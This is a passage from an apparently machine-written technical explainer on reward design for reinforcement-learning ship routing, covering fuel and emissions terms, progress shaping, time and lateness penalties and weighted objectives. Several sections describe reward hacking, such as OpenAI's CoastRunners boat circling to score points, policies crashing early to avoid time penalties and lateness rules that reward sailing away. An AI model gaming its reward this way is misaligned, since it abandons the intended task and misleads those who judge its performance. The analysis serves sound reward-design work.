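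With a head current, predicted fuel falls although the engine works just as hard. The last two rows matter more for choosing a route. Both ships make 12 knots over ground and incur the same fuel penalty, but the one with the current behind it burns little more than a third as much fuel. A policy trained on this penalty would have no fuel-related reason to look for a favourable current. It could also speed up against a head current and incur too small a penalty.

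This is based on the inputs listed in the paper, and the code may convert the speeds. The model also takes position and month as inputs, so it could have learned where currents usually run. The paper's fuel totals probably come from the same model, in which case they would contain the same error and couldn't be used to detect it.

The choice of speed measure has a modest estimated effect on prediction accuracy. In the icebreaker study by Chittamuru and colleagues, replacing speed through water with speed over ground reduced the share of predictions within 15% of the true value from 89–90% to 83%. Kasahara and colleagues found that correcting for currents made almost no difference to their annual models. But these are average errors on voyages that crews had already made. Reinforcement learning searches for actions that score well, so it can steer a ship towards conditions where the model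 underestimates fuel use.

### When fuel is a poor stand-in for emissions

For CO2, fuel is a good measure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/757* (2015), which governs how ships report their emissions, sets these default factors:

| Fuel | Tonnes of CO2 per tonne of fuel |
|---|---|
| Heavy fuel oil | 3.114 |
| Light fuel oil | 3.151 |
| Diesel or gas oil | 3.206 |
| Liquefied natural gas (LNG) | 2.750 |
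| Methanol | 1.375 |

The CO2 factors of the three oil fuels differ by only 3%. On a ship that burns one of them, CO2 emissions equal fuel burned times a constant, so adding a separate CO2 term to the reward has the same effect as raising the fuel weight. Comparisons between different types of fuel also need to account for energy content. Methanol has a low CO2 factor, but it holds only about half as much energy per tonne as oil, so the ship has to burn about twice as much of it.

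Fuel use also tracks most of the greenhouse gas emissions that official inventories count. According to the IMO's *Fourth Greenhouse Gas Study 2020*, CO2 made up 1,056 million of the 1,076 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent that shipping emitted in 2018. The rest was methane and nitrous oxide.

The exception is a ship that runs on LNG, which is mostly methane. Some of the methane passes through the engine unburned, which is called methane slip. As Sustainable Ships' *Emission Properties for EU ETS, FuelEU and IMO Net-Zero* explains, counting this methane significantly raises LNG's emission factor. Suppose 3% of the gas escapes and each tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of CO2. A tonne of LNG then produces the equivalent of 3.5 tonnes of CO2 instead of 2.75. In many gas engines, a larger share escapes at low load, so slowing down cuts greenhouse gas emissions by a smaller percentage than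 it cuts fuel use. The share also varies between engines. Under FuelEU Maritime, the EU law on the greenhouse gas intensity of ship fuels, companies may replace most default factors for onboard emissions with certified measurements, but the factors for CO2 from fossil fuels are fixed, according to ABS's *FuelEU FAQs*.

Emissions of air pollutants depend on more than how much fuel a ship burns. Sulphur oxide (SOx) emissions also depend on the fuel's sulphur content. The global limit on sulphur content is 0.5%, but it falls to 0.1% in emission control areas such as the North Sea and, since May 2025, the Mediterranean. A tonne of fuel at the global limit produces five times as much SOx as a tonne at the stricter limit, but a reward term based only on fuel use penalises both equally.

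Nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions depend on the engine and how it is running. emLab's *AIS-based emissions model*, from a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, uses 12.96 grams of NOx and about 630 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour for main engines. At that ratio, the example voyage at 12 knots would produce about 1.3 tonnes of NOx. In a simulator with fixed factors like these, a separate NOx term adds nothing, because NOx is always proportional to fuel use. The term would affect behaviour differently from the fuel term only if the NOx factor varied with engine load, or if the penalty were higher near populated coasts.

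The CO2-equivalent total above excludes black carbon (soot), which affects both the climate and human health. The IMO study was the first in its series to estimate black carbon emissions, according to CE Delft's *Fourth IMO Greenhouse Gas Study*. It found a 12% increase, according to The Maritime Executive's *Emissions Projected to Rise 50 Percent by 2050*.

### PIER: fuel-saving routes in the Gulf of Mexico

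Two routing systems show how a fuel term works as part of a complete reward. Neither simulates other ships, so they test fuel against time and weather but not against collision risk.

PIER comes from MIT Sea Grant, a marine research programme. Bora, Chalfant and Chryssostomidis (2026) describe it in *Physics-informed offline reinforcement learning eliminates catastrophic fuel waste in maritime routing*. It uses offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of voyages instead of letting it experiment. The voyages themselves are simulated. The team used a year of ship-tracking and ocean data to model how waves, wind and currents change a ship's speed, then generated the training voyages with that model. Every simulated hour, the policy chooses one of seven changes of heading and a speed of 7.2, 9.6 or 12 knots. Its reward is

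$$r_t = -\left(1.0\,\Delta t + 0.3\,\frac{V_t^3\,\Delta t}{1000} + 0.5\,E_t d_t\right) + 0.5\,g_t + b_t,$$

where Δ*t* is the time step in hours, $V_t$ is speed in knots, $E_t$ measures exposure to waves from ahead, $d_t$ is the distance sailed and $g_t$ is the distance gained towards the destination. The last term, $b_t$, is 50 points for arriving or −20 for running out of time.

In an hour at 12 knots in calm water, the ship loses 1 point for time and 0.52 for fuel, and gains 6 for progress. The combined penalty for time and fuel is 0.127 points per mile at 12 knots, 0.132 at 9.6 and 0.154 at 7.2. Full speed therefore gives the lowest penalty per mile in calm water, so any fuel savings have to come mainly from the choice of route.

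The fuel term may share the problem with currents described above. The paper doesn't specify which speed $V_t$ is, but the average fuel score for ships on the direct route implies a speed slightly above 12 knots, the fastest the policy can command. This suggests $V_t$ is the speed after waves, wind and currents have acted on the ship. If so, a head sea that slows the ship also lowers its hourly fuel penalty.

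Bora and colleagues ran 840 simulated voyages per method on seven routes. They compared PIER with great-circle routing, which follows the shortest path over the Earth's surface, and converted fuel to CO2 for a typical bulk carrier. These results cover voyages that arrived, on five of the routes:

| CO2 per voyage | PIER | Great circle | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 171.6 t | 189.8 t | 9.6% |
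| Median | 216.9 t | 218.2 t | 0.6% |
| Worst voyage | 470.8 t | 1,560.4 t | 69.8% |

The large difference between the mean and median savings comes from a few very bad great-circle voyages. PIER emits about 3.4 tonnes of CO2 an hour on the longest route, which it completes in three days. At that rate, a ship would need about 19 days to emit 1,560 tonnes. A real crew would surely have changed course long before then, so the median is probably a better guide to PIER's savings in practice.

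As an example of such waste, the paper cites a real voyage in which a ship took 71 hours to cover 397 miles and emitted an estimated 918 tonnes of CO2. By the paper's fuel formula, the ship would have had to cover those miles at about 34 knots to emit that much. Faulty tracking data seems a likelier explanation than waste.

The other comparisons are less favourable to PIER. A simple greedy heuristic had almost the same mean fuel score across all seven routes (78.8 against PIER's 78.5) and less exposure to waves, although it completed slightly fewer voyages. Varying the speed model's coefficients by 50% gave a 95% range of −37% to 41% for the mean CO2 saving.

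### A container ship from Marseille to Piraeus

Latinopoulos, Zavvos and colleagues (2025), in *Marine Voyage Optimization and Weather Routing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for a medium-sized container ship crossing the Mediterranean. Their fuel model is also XGBoost, but it takes speed through water as an input, along with draught and wind, and so avoids the problem with currents. Fuel enters the reward in two places. At each step before arrival, the reward is

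$$R_t = 1 \cdot D_r - 2 \cdot P_t - 3000 \cdot P_s - \text{(penalty for crossing land)},$$

where $D_r$ is progress towards the destination, $P_t$ is a penalty for lateness and $P_s$ is the difference between the ship's speed and an "optimal" speed. On arrival, the reward also subtracts all the fuel burned on the voyage.

The effect of the 3,000 weight depends on the units, which the paper doesn't state for every term. Suppose the ship sails for an hour at 14 knots and the optimal speed is 13. If progress is in metres and speed in knots, the ship gains about 26,000 points and loses 3,000. If progress is in nautical miles, it gains 14 and still loses 3,000.

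Penalising a ship for deviating from an "optimal" speed also builds the designer's choice of speed into the reward, so a ship that goes slower loses points even if it saves fuel. The deduction on arrival measures fuel directly, but it comes late. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and hourly steps, at departure a deduction 79 hours away counts for less than half its full value.

The baseline was the shortest route at a constant 14 knots, which used 126,382 litres of fuel. DDPG, a learning algorithm that can choose any speed between 8 and 22 knots, saved 12.6%. DDQN, a learning algorithm that chooses whole-knot speeds, saved 8.7%, but part of that saving came from arriving late. It took 85.8 hours, missing the arrival window of 74 hours plus or minus 10. Tabu search, a conventional optimisation method, used about 1% less fuel than DDPG.

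The choice of baseline also makes these savings hard to interpret. The paper describes speeds below 13 knots as too slow to arrive on time, which implies that 13 knots was fast enough. Under the square law, sailing the baseline route at 13 knots instead of 14 would save about 14%, more than either learned policy saved. Fuel use may depend less on speed in the paper's model, but a fair test of the routing would still compare voyages with the same arrival time.

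The policies also depended on the weather they had trained in. When Latinopoulos and colleagues applied the DDQN policy to a different date, the ship ended up far from its destination. After 130 more training episodes, the ship reached its destination again and saved 7.9%. DDPG needed 250 more episodes and then saved 12.1%.

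## The progress, arrival and lateness terms

The safety and fuel terms only subtract points. A ship that never left its berth would meet no traffic and burn almost no fuel, so it would lose almost no points. The reward therefore also has to give points for making the voyage and for finishing it on time.

### Why an arrival bonus is not enough

The simplest reward for a voyage is a single bonus on arrival, but an untrained policy almost never earns it. In the 240-mile example voyage, which is divided into 200 six-minute steps, a ship that sailed at 12 knots and picked a random heading at every step would typically finish about 17 miles from where it started. Repeated attempts would earn no bonus, so the algorithm would have no basis for preferring one action to another.

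Short tasks are easier to learn from a reward given only at the end. Zhao, Yu and Fu (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Reinforcement Learning-based Collision Avoidance*, trained a simulated 330-metre tanker to avoid one other ship and return to its route within ten minutes. The policy chose one of three rudder commands every ten seconds, so a run had at most 60 decisions. With a reward given only at the end, 88% to 95% of runs succeeded. However, *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) warns that rewarding a ship only at the final step makes compliance with traffic rules much harder to learn.

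One remedy is to make the target bigger at first. In the reward of Zhang and colleagues, the arrival radius on training voyage *e* is, in nautical miles,

$$\omega(e) = 5\left(1-\frac{e}{N_e}\right) + \omega_f\,\min\left(\frac{e}{N_e},\,1\right),$$

where $N_e$ sets how many voyages the shrinking takes and $\omega_f$ is the final radius. If the final radius were 1 mile, the radius halfway through would be 3 miles. From 240 miles away, a ship on a straight course has to aim within 1.2 degrees to hit a 5-mile circle and within a quarter of a degree to hit a 1-mile one. On a 46-hour test voyage, the policy that Zhang and colleagues trained without the shrinking radius failed to arrive, though on one of the two 21-hour voyages it earned a slightly higher return than the policy trained with it.

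Some designers instead set a stricter distance threshold than the task requires. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes a vessel that collects floating waste. Its distance threshold is deliberately smaller than the distance at which it can capture an item, presumably to teach it to drive through the target rather than stop at the edge.

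### Progress adds up to the same total on every route

A bigger target does little for a ship that is still 200 miles away. Most designers therefore also pay for progress at every step, as Zhang and colleagues do at 1.5 points a mile. Over a voyage of *T* steps, these payments add up to

$$1.5\sum_{t=1}^{T}(d_{t-1}-d_t) = 1.5\,(d_0-d_T).$$

Every distance except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these distances cancel. A completed 240-mile voyage therefore earns 360 progress points whether the ship sails straight there or makes a detour. In the crossing example, the ship earns less than usual during the 40-degree turn, but it earns the difference back afterwards because it has more distance left to close. The detour lowers the total reward only through the fuel and time terms, which account for the extra fuel and time it actually takes.

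The flat penalty of 1 point for each step that ends farther from port does not cancel in this way. Suppose a ship has to round a headland and spends 12 steps moving away from its destination. It later regains the points it lost through the progress term during those steps, but not the 12 points it lost through the flat penalty, which equal the reward for 8 miles of progress. The flat penalty therefore favours any route on which the straight-line distance to port keeps falling.

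Discounting also prevents the cancellation, because it makes early progress count for more than late progress. The table shows the total progress reward for the 240-mile voyage at three speeds. The last column uses a corrected formula, explained below.

| Speed | Steps | Plain sum | Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Corrected and discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 240 | 360 | 137 | 360 |
| 12 knots | 200 | 360 | 156 | 360 |
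| 15 knots | 160 | 360 | 180 | 360 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, sailing at 15 knots instead of 12 earns 24 extra points, even though the reward has no term for speed. Discounting already penalizes time, so adding a time penalty would penalize it twice.

### Potential-based shaping

The correction comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They asked when a designer can add a *shaping reward*, meaning extra reward that guides learning and doesn't measure a wanted outcome, without changing which policy is best. Their answer starts from a *potential* Φ, any function that assigns a number to each state. For a move from state *s* to state *s′*, the designer adds

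$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

with the same discount factor γ that the training uses. The discounted sum over a voyage is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential counts as zero when the voyage ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That term is the same for every voyage from the same starting point, so it can't make one policy better than another. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

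For a ship, the obvious potential is −1.5 times the distance to port, which gives a shaping reward of 1.5(*d* − γ*d′*). Without discounting (γ = 1), this equals the progress term of Zhang and colleagues. The last column of the table shows the reward with γ = 0.99.

The formula can reward a ship for moving away from port. At 240 miles out, it gives 5.4 points for a step towards port at 12 knots, 3.6 for standing still and 1.8 for sailing directly away. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that any continuous negative potential rewards small retreats like this. A ship gains no advantage from this overall, because standing still forever would earn it 3.6/(1 − 0.99) = 360 points from shaping, the same as arriving. The incentive to arrive therefore has to come from the arrival bonus.

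The condition on endings applies to every way a run can end, including time-outs. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a simulator and benchmark for ship navigation, handles this correctly. Its potential is minus the distance to the goal in units of 100 metres, and drops to zero at the end of a run even if the ship has only run out of steps. If a collision also ends the run, however, the ship can gain reward by colliding. Five kilometres from the goal, the potential is −50, so a collision there brings 50 points of shaping and a penalty of only 20 (both before a common scaling factor). The ship would have received the same 50 points over the rest of the run had it sailed on, and by colliding it loses the chance of a 200-point goal bonus. But a policy that has never reached the goal has never received that bonus, so training may at first favour the 30-point net gain from colliding.

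The theorem therefore guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that training will find it quickly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) stresses this limit. The choice of potential affects training speed, and *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) explains that the ideal potential approximates the best return available from each state. Where land lies between ship and port, distance along a navigable route should reflect that return better than straight-line distance.

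### Rewards a ship can collect by circling

A progress term is no longer harmless if it rewards a ship for approaching port but doesn't penalize it for moving away. Suppose a ship earns 1.5 points per mile of approach and sails around a circle 2 miles across, just outside port. Each lap takes 31 minutes at 12 knots and earns 3 points for the 2 miles of approach. Ten laps earn as much as the 30-point arrival bonus, and the ship can keep circling to earn more.

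In a 1998 passage that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm report that they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025) likewise rewards its vehicle on every step that takes it forward through a corridor and does not penalise it for going back. As printed, the reward depends on how far along the corridor the vehicle is, not on how far it has just moved, so the vehicle could also collect reward by creeping forward or by shuttling back and forth near the exit.

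The best-known case also involves a boat. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training a policy on CoastRunners, a racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course but get no direct reward for progress around it. The policy learned to turn the boat in a large circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

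The targets came from the game's own scoring, not from OpenAI, which had assumed that a high score meant a well-run race. Google DeepMind (2020) presents them as a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based, which describes their structure well. But potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it preserves the best policy for the underlying reward, which already favoured circling.

Rewards for pointing the right way have a milder form of the problem. Lin and colleagues reward a ship both for making progress and for pointing at the destination. If a ship collected 1 point per step for a perfect heading throughout the example voyage, it would earn 200 points at 12 knots and 240 at 10 knots, because the slower voyage has more steps. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* instead penalizes the heading error, in proportion to one minus its cosine,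 so a ship with a perfect heading loses nothing however long it takes. The penalty also stops during a lasting encounter with another ship, so it doesn't discourage an evasive turn.

One of the six reward designs tested by Zhao, Yu and Fu combines rewards at each step with a bonus for arriving quickly. At each ten-second step, the ship receives up to 0.125 points for following the route's heading and up to another 0.125 for staying near the route. On arrival, it receives 5 × (1 − *T*/600) points, where *T* is the time taken in seconds. Ten seconds of delay therefore reduces the arrival bonus by 0.083 points but can add up to 0.25 points in step rewards. Zhao, Yu and Fu call the heading reward potential-based, but it depends on the current heading rather than a change in potential, so it doesn't cancel out over the voyage. The policy had little chance to exploit this because it controlled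 only the tanker's rudder, and average times across the designs differed by less than six seconds. A policy that also controlled speed could increase its total reward by slowing down.

### Time penalties and early crashes

A charge for every time step counteracts this kind of dawdling. Meyer and colleagues needed one because their path-following reward pays a boat for being on the path even when it isn't moving. For a boat on the path and pointing along it, with speed *u*, top speed *U* and path weight λ (between 0 and 1), the reward away from obstacles is

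$$r = \lambda\left(1 + 2\,\frac{u}{U}\right) - 1.2\,\lambda.$$

The last part is the time penalty, which Meyer and colleagues set so that the reward would be zero at a tenth of full speed. A stopped boat gets −0.2λ per step and a boat at full speed gets 1.8λ.

The boat moves at up to 2 metres per second, and each step lasts 0.14 seconds. Without the time penalty, a 400-metre path would earn about 4,290λ at full speed and 5,710λ at half speed, so going slower would earn more. With the penalty, the totals are 2,570λ and 2,290λ. Of the 1.2λ penalty per step, 1.0λ cancels the reward for being on the path, which leaves a net time penalty of 0.2λ per step.

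A time penalty stops when the run ends, and a collision ends the run. A policy that doesn't expect to arrive can therefore lose fewer points by crashing at once than by carrying on. Without discounting, this happens when more than *C*/*c* steps remain, where *C* is the collision penalty and *c* is the penalty per step. The example task in the simulator *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) deducts 0.1 points per step and 100 for a collision, so the threshold is 1,000 steps. Discounting reduces the risk by capping that task's total future time penalty at 10 points with γ = 0.99 and at 100 points with γ = 0.999. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) leaves a wider margin. It deducts 0.01 points per step, 50 for running out of time and 300 for a collision, which puts the undiscounted threshold at 25,000 steps.

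In Meyer and colleagues' reward, the margin depends on λ, because the collision penalty is 2,000 × (1 − λ). A boat stuck far from its path loses 1.2λ per step. With their discount factor of 0.999, the discounted loss can total up to 1,200λ.

| Path weight λ | Collision costs | Staying stuck costs up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 1,080 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1,200 |

At λ = 0.9, a boat that would otherwise be stuck for more than half a minute earns more reward by crashing. A boat with open water ahead still has an incentive to avoid crashing, because a crash would forfeit the reward for each further step at full speed. The risk that the policy favors crashing is greatest in dead ends and early in training, before it has learned to make progress. A designer can remove this risk by making the collision penalty larger than the total time penalty a run could accumulate.

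### A lateness rule that can reward retreat

The only time penalty in Zhang and colleagues' reward is 0.1 points per remaining mile after the deadline. The conditions for lateness and for moving away overlap, so the penalty for a ship that is both late and moving away depends on how a programmer resolves the overlap.

This example assumes that the program checks the conditions in the order printed and applies only the first that fits. A late ship is 100 miles from port and covers 1 mile per step. If it approaches, it gains 1.5 points for progress and loses 9.9 for lateness, a total of −8.4 before fuel and risk. If it retreats, it loses 1.5 points for negative progress and 1.0 for moving away, but the lateness penalty does not apply, so the total is −2.5.

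| How the program treats the overlap | One mile closer | One mile farther |
|---|---|---|
| Printed order, first match only | −8.4 | −2.5 |
| Lateness checked before retreat | −8.4 | −11.6 |
| Both charges apply | −8.4 | −12.6 |

In the first row, the step away scores better whenever the ship is more than about 40 miles out. Sailing away can also score better over a longer period. A ship that sails the whole 100 miles to port loses 315 points, even after the arrival bonus, while one that sails directly away for the same 100 steps loses 250. A ship that circled the port in a very slow outward spiral, so that every step counted as moving away, would lose little more than 100.

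Zhang and colleagues' actual code may handle the overlap differently. The repair is to make each charge a separate term:

$$b_t = 30\,A_t - 1.0\,M_t - 0.1\,d_t\,L_t.$$

Here $A_t$ is 1 if the ship has arrived, $M_t$ is 1 if it has moved away, and $L_t$ is 1 if it is late and has not arrived. Each is otherwise 0. This gives the last row of the table, regardless of the order in which the conditions are checked. Dropping the fixed penalty for moving away would also work, because the progress term already penalizes it.

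Even after the repair, the penalty depends on miles remaining and not directly on hours late. In the example voyage, a ship that keeps to 10 knots is 40 miles short at the deadline. With six-minute steps, it loses 78 points by the time it arrives four hours late. If it were only 20 miles short, and so two hours late, it would lose 19 points, about a quarter of the penalty for half the delay.

### Deadlines and time costs

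A lateness penalty and a time penalty both discourage slow voyages, but they treat early arrival differently. A time penalty applies equally to every hour at sea, so arriving an hour early improves the reward as much as avoiding an hour's delay. A lateness penalty applies only to hours after the deadline, so a ship that speeds up to arrive early burns extra fuel and gains nothing from this term.

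The example voyage shows the difference. Suppose the reward values one hour at the same number of points as *c* tonnes of fuel. Under a time cost, the ship should minimise

$$20\left(\frac{v}{12}\right)^2 + c\cdot\frac{240}{v},$$

where *v* is its speed in knots, the first part is the fuel burned and the second is the cost of the time at sea. The best speed is the cube root of 864*c*. Under a deadline of 20 hours, the second part becomes *c* times the hours late.

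| Value of one hour | Best voyage with a time cost | Best voyage with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 t of fuel | 9.5 knots, 5 h 12 min late, 12.6 t | the same |
| 2 t | 12 knots, on time, 20.0 t | the same |
| 3 t | 13.7 knots, 2 h 32 min early, 26.2 t | 12 knots, on time, 20.0 t |
| 4 t | 15.1 knots, 4 h 8 min early, 31.7 t | 12 knots, on time, 20.0 t |

A penalty on time taken makes the ship punctual at only one value, 2 tonnes an hour, and that value would change with the distance, the hull or the schedule. The deadline works at any value from 2 tonnes upwards, so the designer doesn't need to find an exact value. For a cargo ship with a booked berth, the deadline better describes what the operator wants. A penalty on time taken suits work with no appointment to keep, such as collecting floating waste, where finishing sooner frees the vessel for more work.

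Unlike a time penalty that is the same at every step, a deadline requires the policy to observe the time remaining. The best voyage in calm, empty water arrives with no time to spare, so a ship that detours around another will be late unless it speeds up afterwards. The policy needs to know the time remaining to judge how much to speed up or how much margin to keep, but the policy of Zhang and colleagues does not observe it.

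## Adding the terms with weights

The reward function has to combine the safety, fuel, progress and lateness terms into one number at each step, usually by multiplying each term by a fixed weight and adding the results. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls this by far the most popular way to combine objectives in problems of this kind.

### The weighted sum

With *m* terms, the reward at step *t* is

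$$r_t = w_1 r_{1,t} + w_2 r_{2,t} + \dots + w_m r_{m,t},$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the value of term *i* and $w_i$ is its weight. The return splits up in the same way:

$$G = w_1 G_1 + w_2 G_2 + \dots + w_m G_m,$$

where $G_i$ is the total of term *i* over the voyage. Averages over many voyages split up like this too. As *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes, maximising a weighted sum of objectives is therefore the same problem as ordinary reinforcement learning with the summed reward, and any standard algorithm can work on it.

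The algorithm then learns only from the total. According to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO uses a single weighted "advantage", which is how much better an action did than expected. A turn that gains 5 points for clearance and loses 5 for fuel has the same effect on training as an action that changes neither.

Only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is best. An hour counts as much as two tonnes of fuel whether the reward subtracts 1 point per tonne and 2 per hour, or 10 and 20. The second reward makes every return ten times as large, so the policies keep the same ranking. In this sense, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, as Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*.

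Adding a positive constant to the reward at every step raises the total more on a slower voyage, which has more steps. A reward for pointing the right way has the same effect.

The absolute size of the rewards still affects training. PPO penalises the squared errors of the network that estimates returns. In *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020) subtract 10,000 points for a collision. A collision that the network fails to predict adds as much squared error as 100 million steps with an error of 1 each. Their version of PPO also includes a small bonus for randomness, with a coefficient of 0.01, to keep the policy trying new actions. If every reward were a thousand times larger, this bonus would stay the same and could be too small to matter. Many PPO programs rescale the advantages to prevent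 that, but the prediction errors still grow with the rewards.

### Units, step length and the number of steps

A weight means little without its units. Suppose a reward subtracts 1 point per hour and 0.1 points per kilogram of fuel. On the example voyage at 12 knots, the ship loses 2,000 points for fuel and 20 for time, even though the fuel weight is the smaller number. With these weights, an hour is worth only 10 kilograms of fuel, and the reward is highest at about 2 knots. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) warn in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that an objective on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even with a small weight.

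Step length can also change the balance between the terms, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' reward. The table shows the undiscounted totals for the 20-hour voyage at 12 knots.

| Reward term | 200 steps of 6 minutes | 1,200 steps of 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points on arrival | 30 | 30 |
| 1.5 points per mile of progress | 360 | 360 |
| −1 point per tonne burned during the step | −20 | −20 |
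| −1 point per step for each tonne per hour | −200 | −1,200 |
| −0.1 points per step | −20 | −120 |

The values in the last two rows grow sixfold because those terms add a penalty at every step. Multiplying such terms by the step length fixes this, as the PIER routing system does for time and fuel. One-off terms, such as a collision penalty, don't need this correction.

The discount factor also needs adjusting when the step length changes. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its value after 69 steps, which is nearly seven hours with six-minute steps but just over one hour with one-minute steps. A designer who switches from six-minute to one-minute steps would have to raise γ to about 0.9983 to keep the same discount per hour.

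Longer voyages also have more steps, so terms that accumulate at each step grow relative to terms that are applied once. At 12 knots, a 60-mile trip uses 5 tonnes of fuel and a 480-mile trip uses 40. If the penalty is 1 point per tonne, a 30-point arrival bonus is six times the fuel penalty on the short trip and three-quarters of it on the long one. A policy trained on both trips is, in effect, trained with two different weightings of fuel against arrival.

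A term's influence depends on how much its weighted total differs between the policies that the ship could realistically follow, not on its share of the return. In the table, progress earns 360 points, but without discounting it does not affect the choice between two completed voyages, because both earn the full amount.

### How speed responds to the time weight

With a cost for time, the best constant speed for the example voyage is the cube root of 864 times the value of an hour in tonnes of fuel. Call that value *k*. It is the time weight divided by the fuel weight. Raising the speed *v* increases the fuel burned, $20(v/12)^2$, and reduces the cost of time, $240k/v$. The best speed is the one at which the two changes cancel:

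$$\frac{40\,v}{144} - \frac{240\,k}{v^2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v^3 = 864\,k \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \sqrt[3]{864\,k}.$$

The last column of the table shows what each choice would cost an operator who really values an hour at 2 tonnes.

| Value of an hour, *k* | Best speed | Time at sea | Fuel | Cost if an hour is worth 2 t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 t | 9.5 knots | 25 h 12 min | 12.6 t | 63.0 t |
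| 2 t | 12.0 knots | 20 h | 20.0 t | 60.0 t |
| 4 t | 15.1 knots | 15 h 52 min | 31.7 t | 63.5 t |

Speed responds weakly to the time weight. Doubling *k* raises the best speed by only 26%, and doubling the speed takes an eightfold increase in *k*. A 10% change in *k* moves the speed by about 3%, which random variation between training runs could easily hide. Designers should therefore try weights that differ by a factor of two or more. Fuel responds more strongly, rising by 59% each time *k* doubles.

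Because the response is weak, an operator who sets *k* at half or twice its true value raises the total cost by only 5 or 6%. But the ship then arrives five hours late or four hours early, and the small increase assumes that every hour costs the same, which isn't true for a ship with a booked berth.

The cube root comes from the cube law, which has fuel per hour rising as the cube of speed. If fuel per hour rises as speed to the power *n* instead, the best speed rises as the *n*th root of *k*. With the exponent of 1.8 measured on a tanker at low speeds, doubling *k* would raise the best speed by 47%. Raising *k* also has no effect once the best speed reaches a speed limit. If the simulator allows at most 14 knots, every *k* above about 3.2 gives the same 14-knot voyage.

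### The Pareto front

The weights determine which of the achievable trade-offs a ship makes. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

On the example voyage, a steady 12 knots dominates sailing half the distance at 10 knots and half at 15, which takes just as long and burns 2.6 tonnes more fuel. Neither a steady 10 knots nor a steady 12 knots dominates the other, because the slower speed burns less fuel but takes longer.

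If every weight is positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is always on the front, a classical result restated in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026). Any policy that dominated the top-scoring policy would have a higher weighted sum, because it would score at least as well on every term and better on at least one. If a weight is zero, the guarantee weakens because two policies that differ only on the ignored objective have the same sum.

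However, some policies on the front are not the best choice for any set of weights. Suppose a ship can follow only three policies, with these scores for fuel saving and clearance (higher is better).

| Policy | Fuel saving | Clearance | Weighted sum with fuel weight *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel saver | 10 | 0 | 10*w* |
| Wide berth | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − *w*) |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The clearance weight is 1 − *w*. Neither extreme dominates the compromise, so all three policies are on the front. But no weights select the compromise, because it always scores 4 and, for any *w*, either the fuel saver or the wide berth scores at least 5. If a designer slowly raised the clearance weight, the best policy would remain the fuel saver until *w* fell to 0.5, then switch directly to the wide berth. If the compromise scored 6 on both objectives, it would win for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6.

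In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) call it a fundamental disadvantage of linear weights that they cannot find deterministic policies in the concave (inward-curving) parts of the front. A deterministic policy always responds to the same situation in the same way.

However, a ship that alternated between the fuel saver and the wide berth would average 5 on both objectives, which is better than the compromise. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows more generally that when policies can be randomized, the set of achievable averages has no inward curves, so weighted sums can reach every point on its front. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that even when the averages are combined nonlinearly, a mixture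 of deterministic policies is optimal, and it needs at most as many policies as there are objectives.

At *w* = 0.5, the fuel saver, the wide berth and every mixture of them tie at 5. Training could reach a given mixture, but it could also settle on any other or on a pure extreme, so someone still has to choose the mixture on purpose.

### The average voyage and the single voyage

No single voyage scores the average of 5 and 5, and half the voyages have a clearance score of zero. This matters if the operator wants each voyage to score well, not just the average over many voyages.

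Suppose an operator judges results by the lower of the two scores, so that a high score on one objective can't make up for a low score on the other. This rule is a *utility function*, which turns several scores into one measure of how good the outcome is. The operator can average each score across voyages and then apply the function, or apply it to each voyage and then average the results.

| Policy | Average scores | Utility of the average | Average utility per voyage |
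|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel saver | 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide berth | 0 and 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating between them | 5 and 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Compromise | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |

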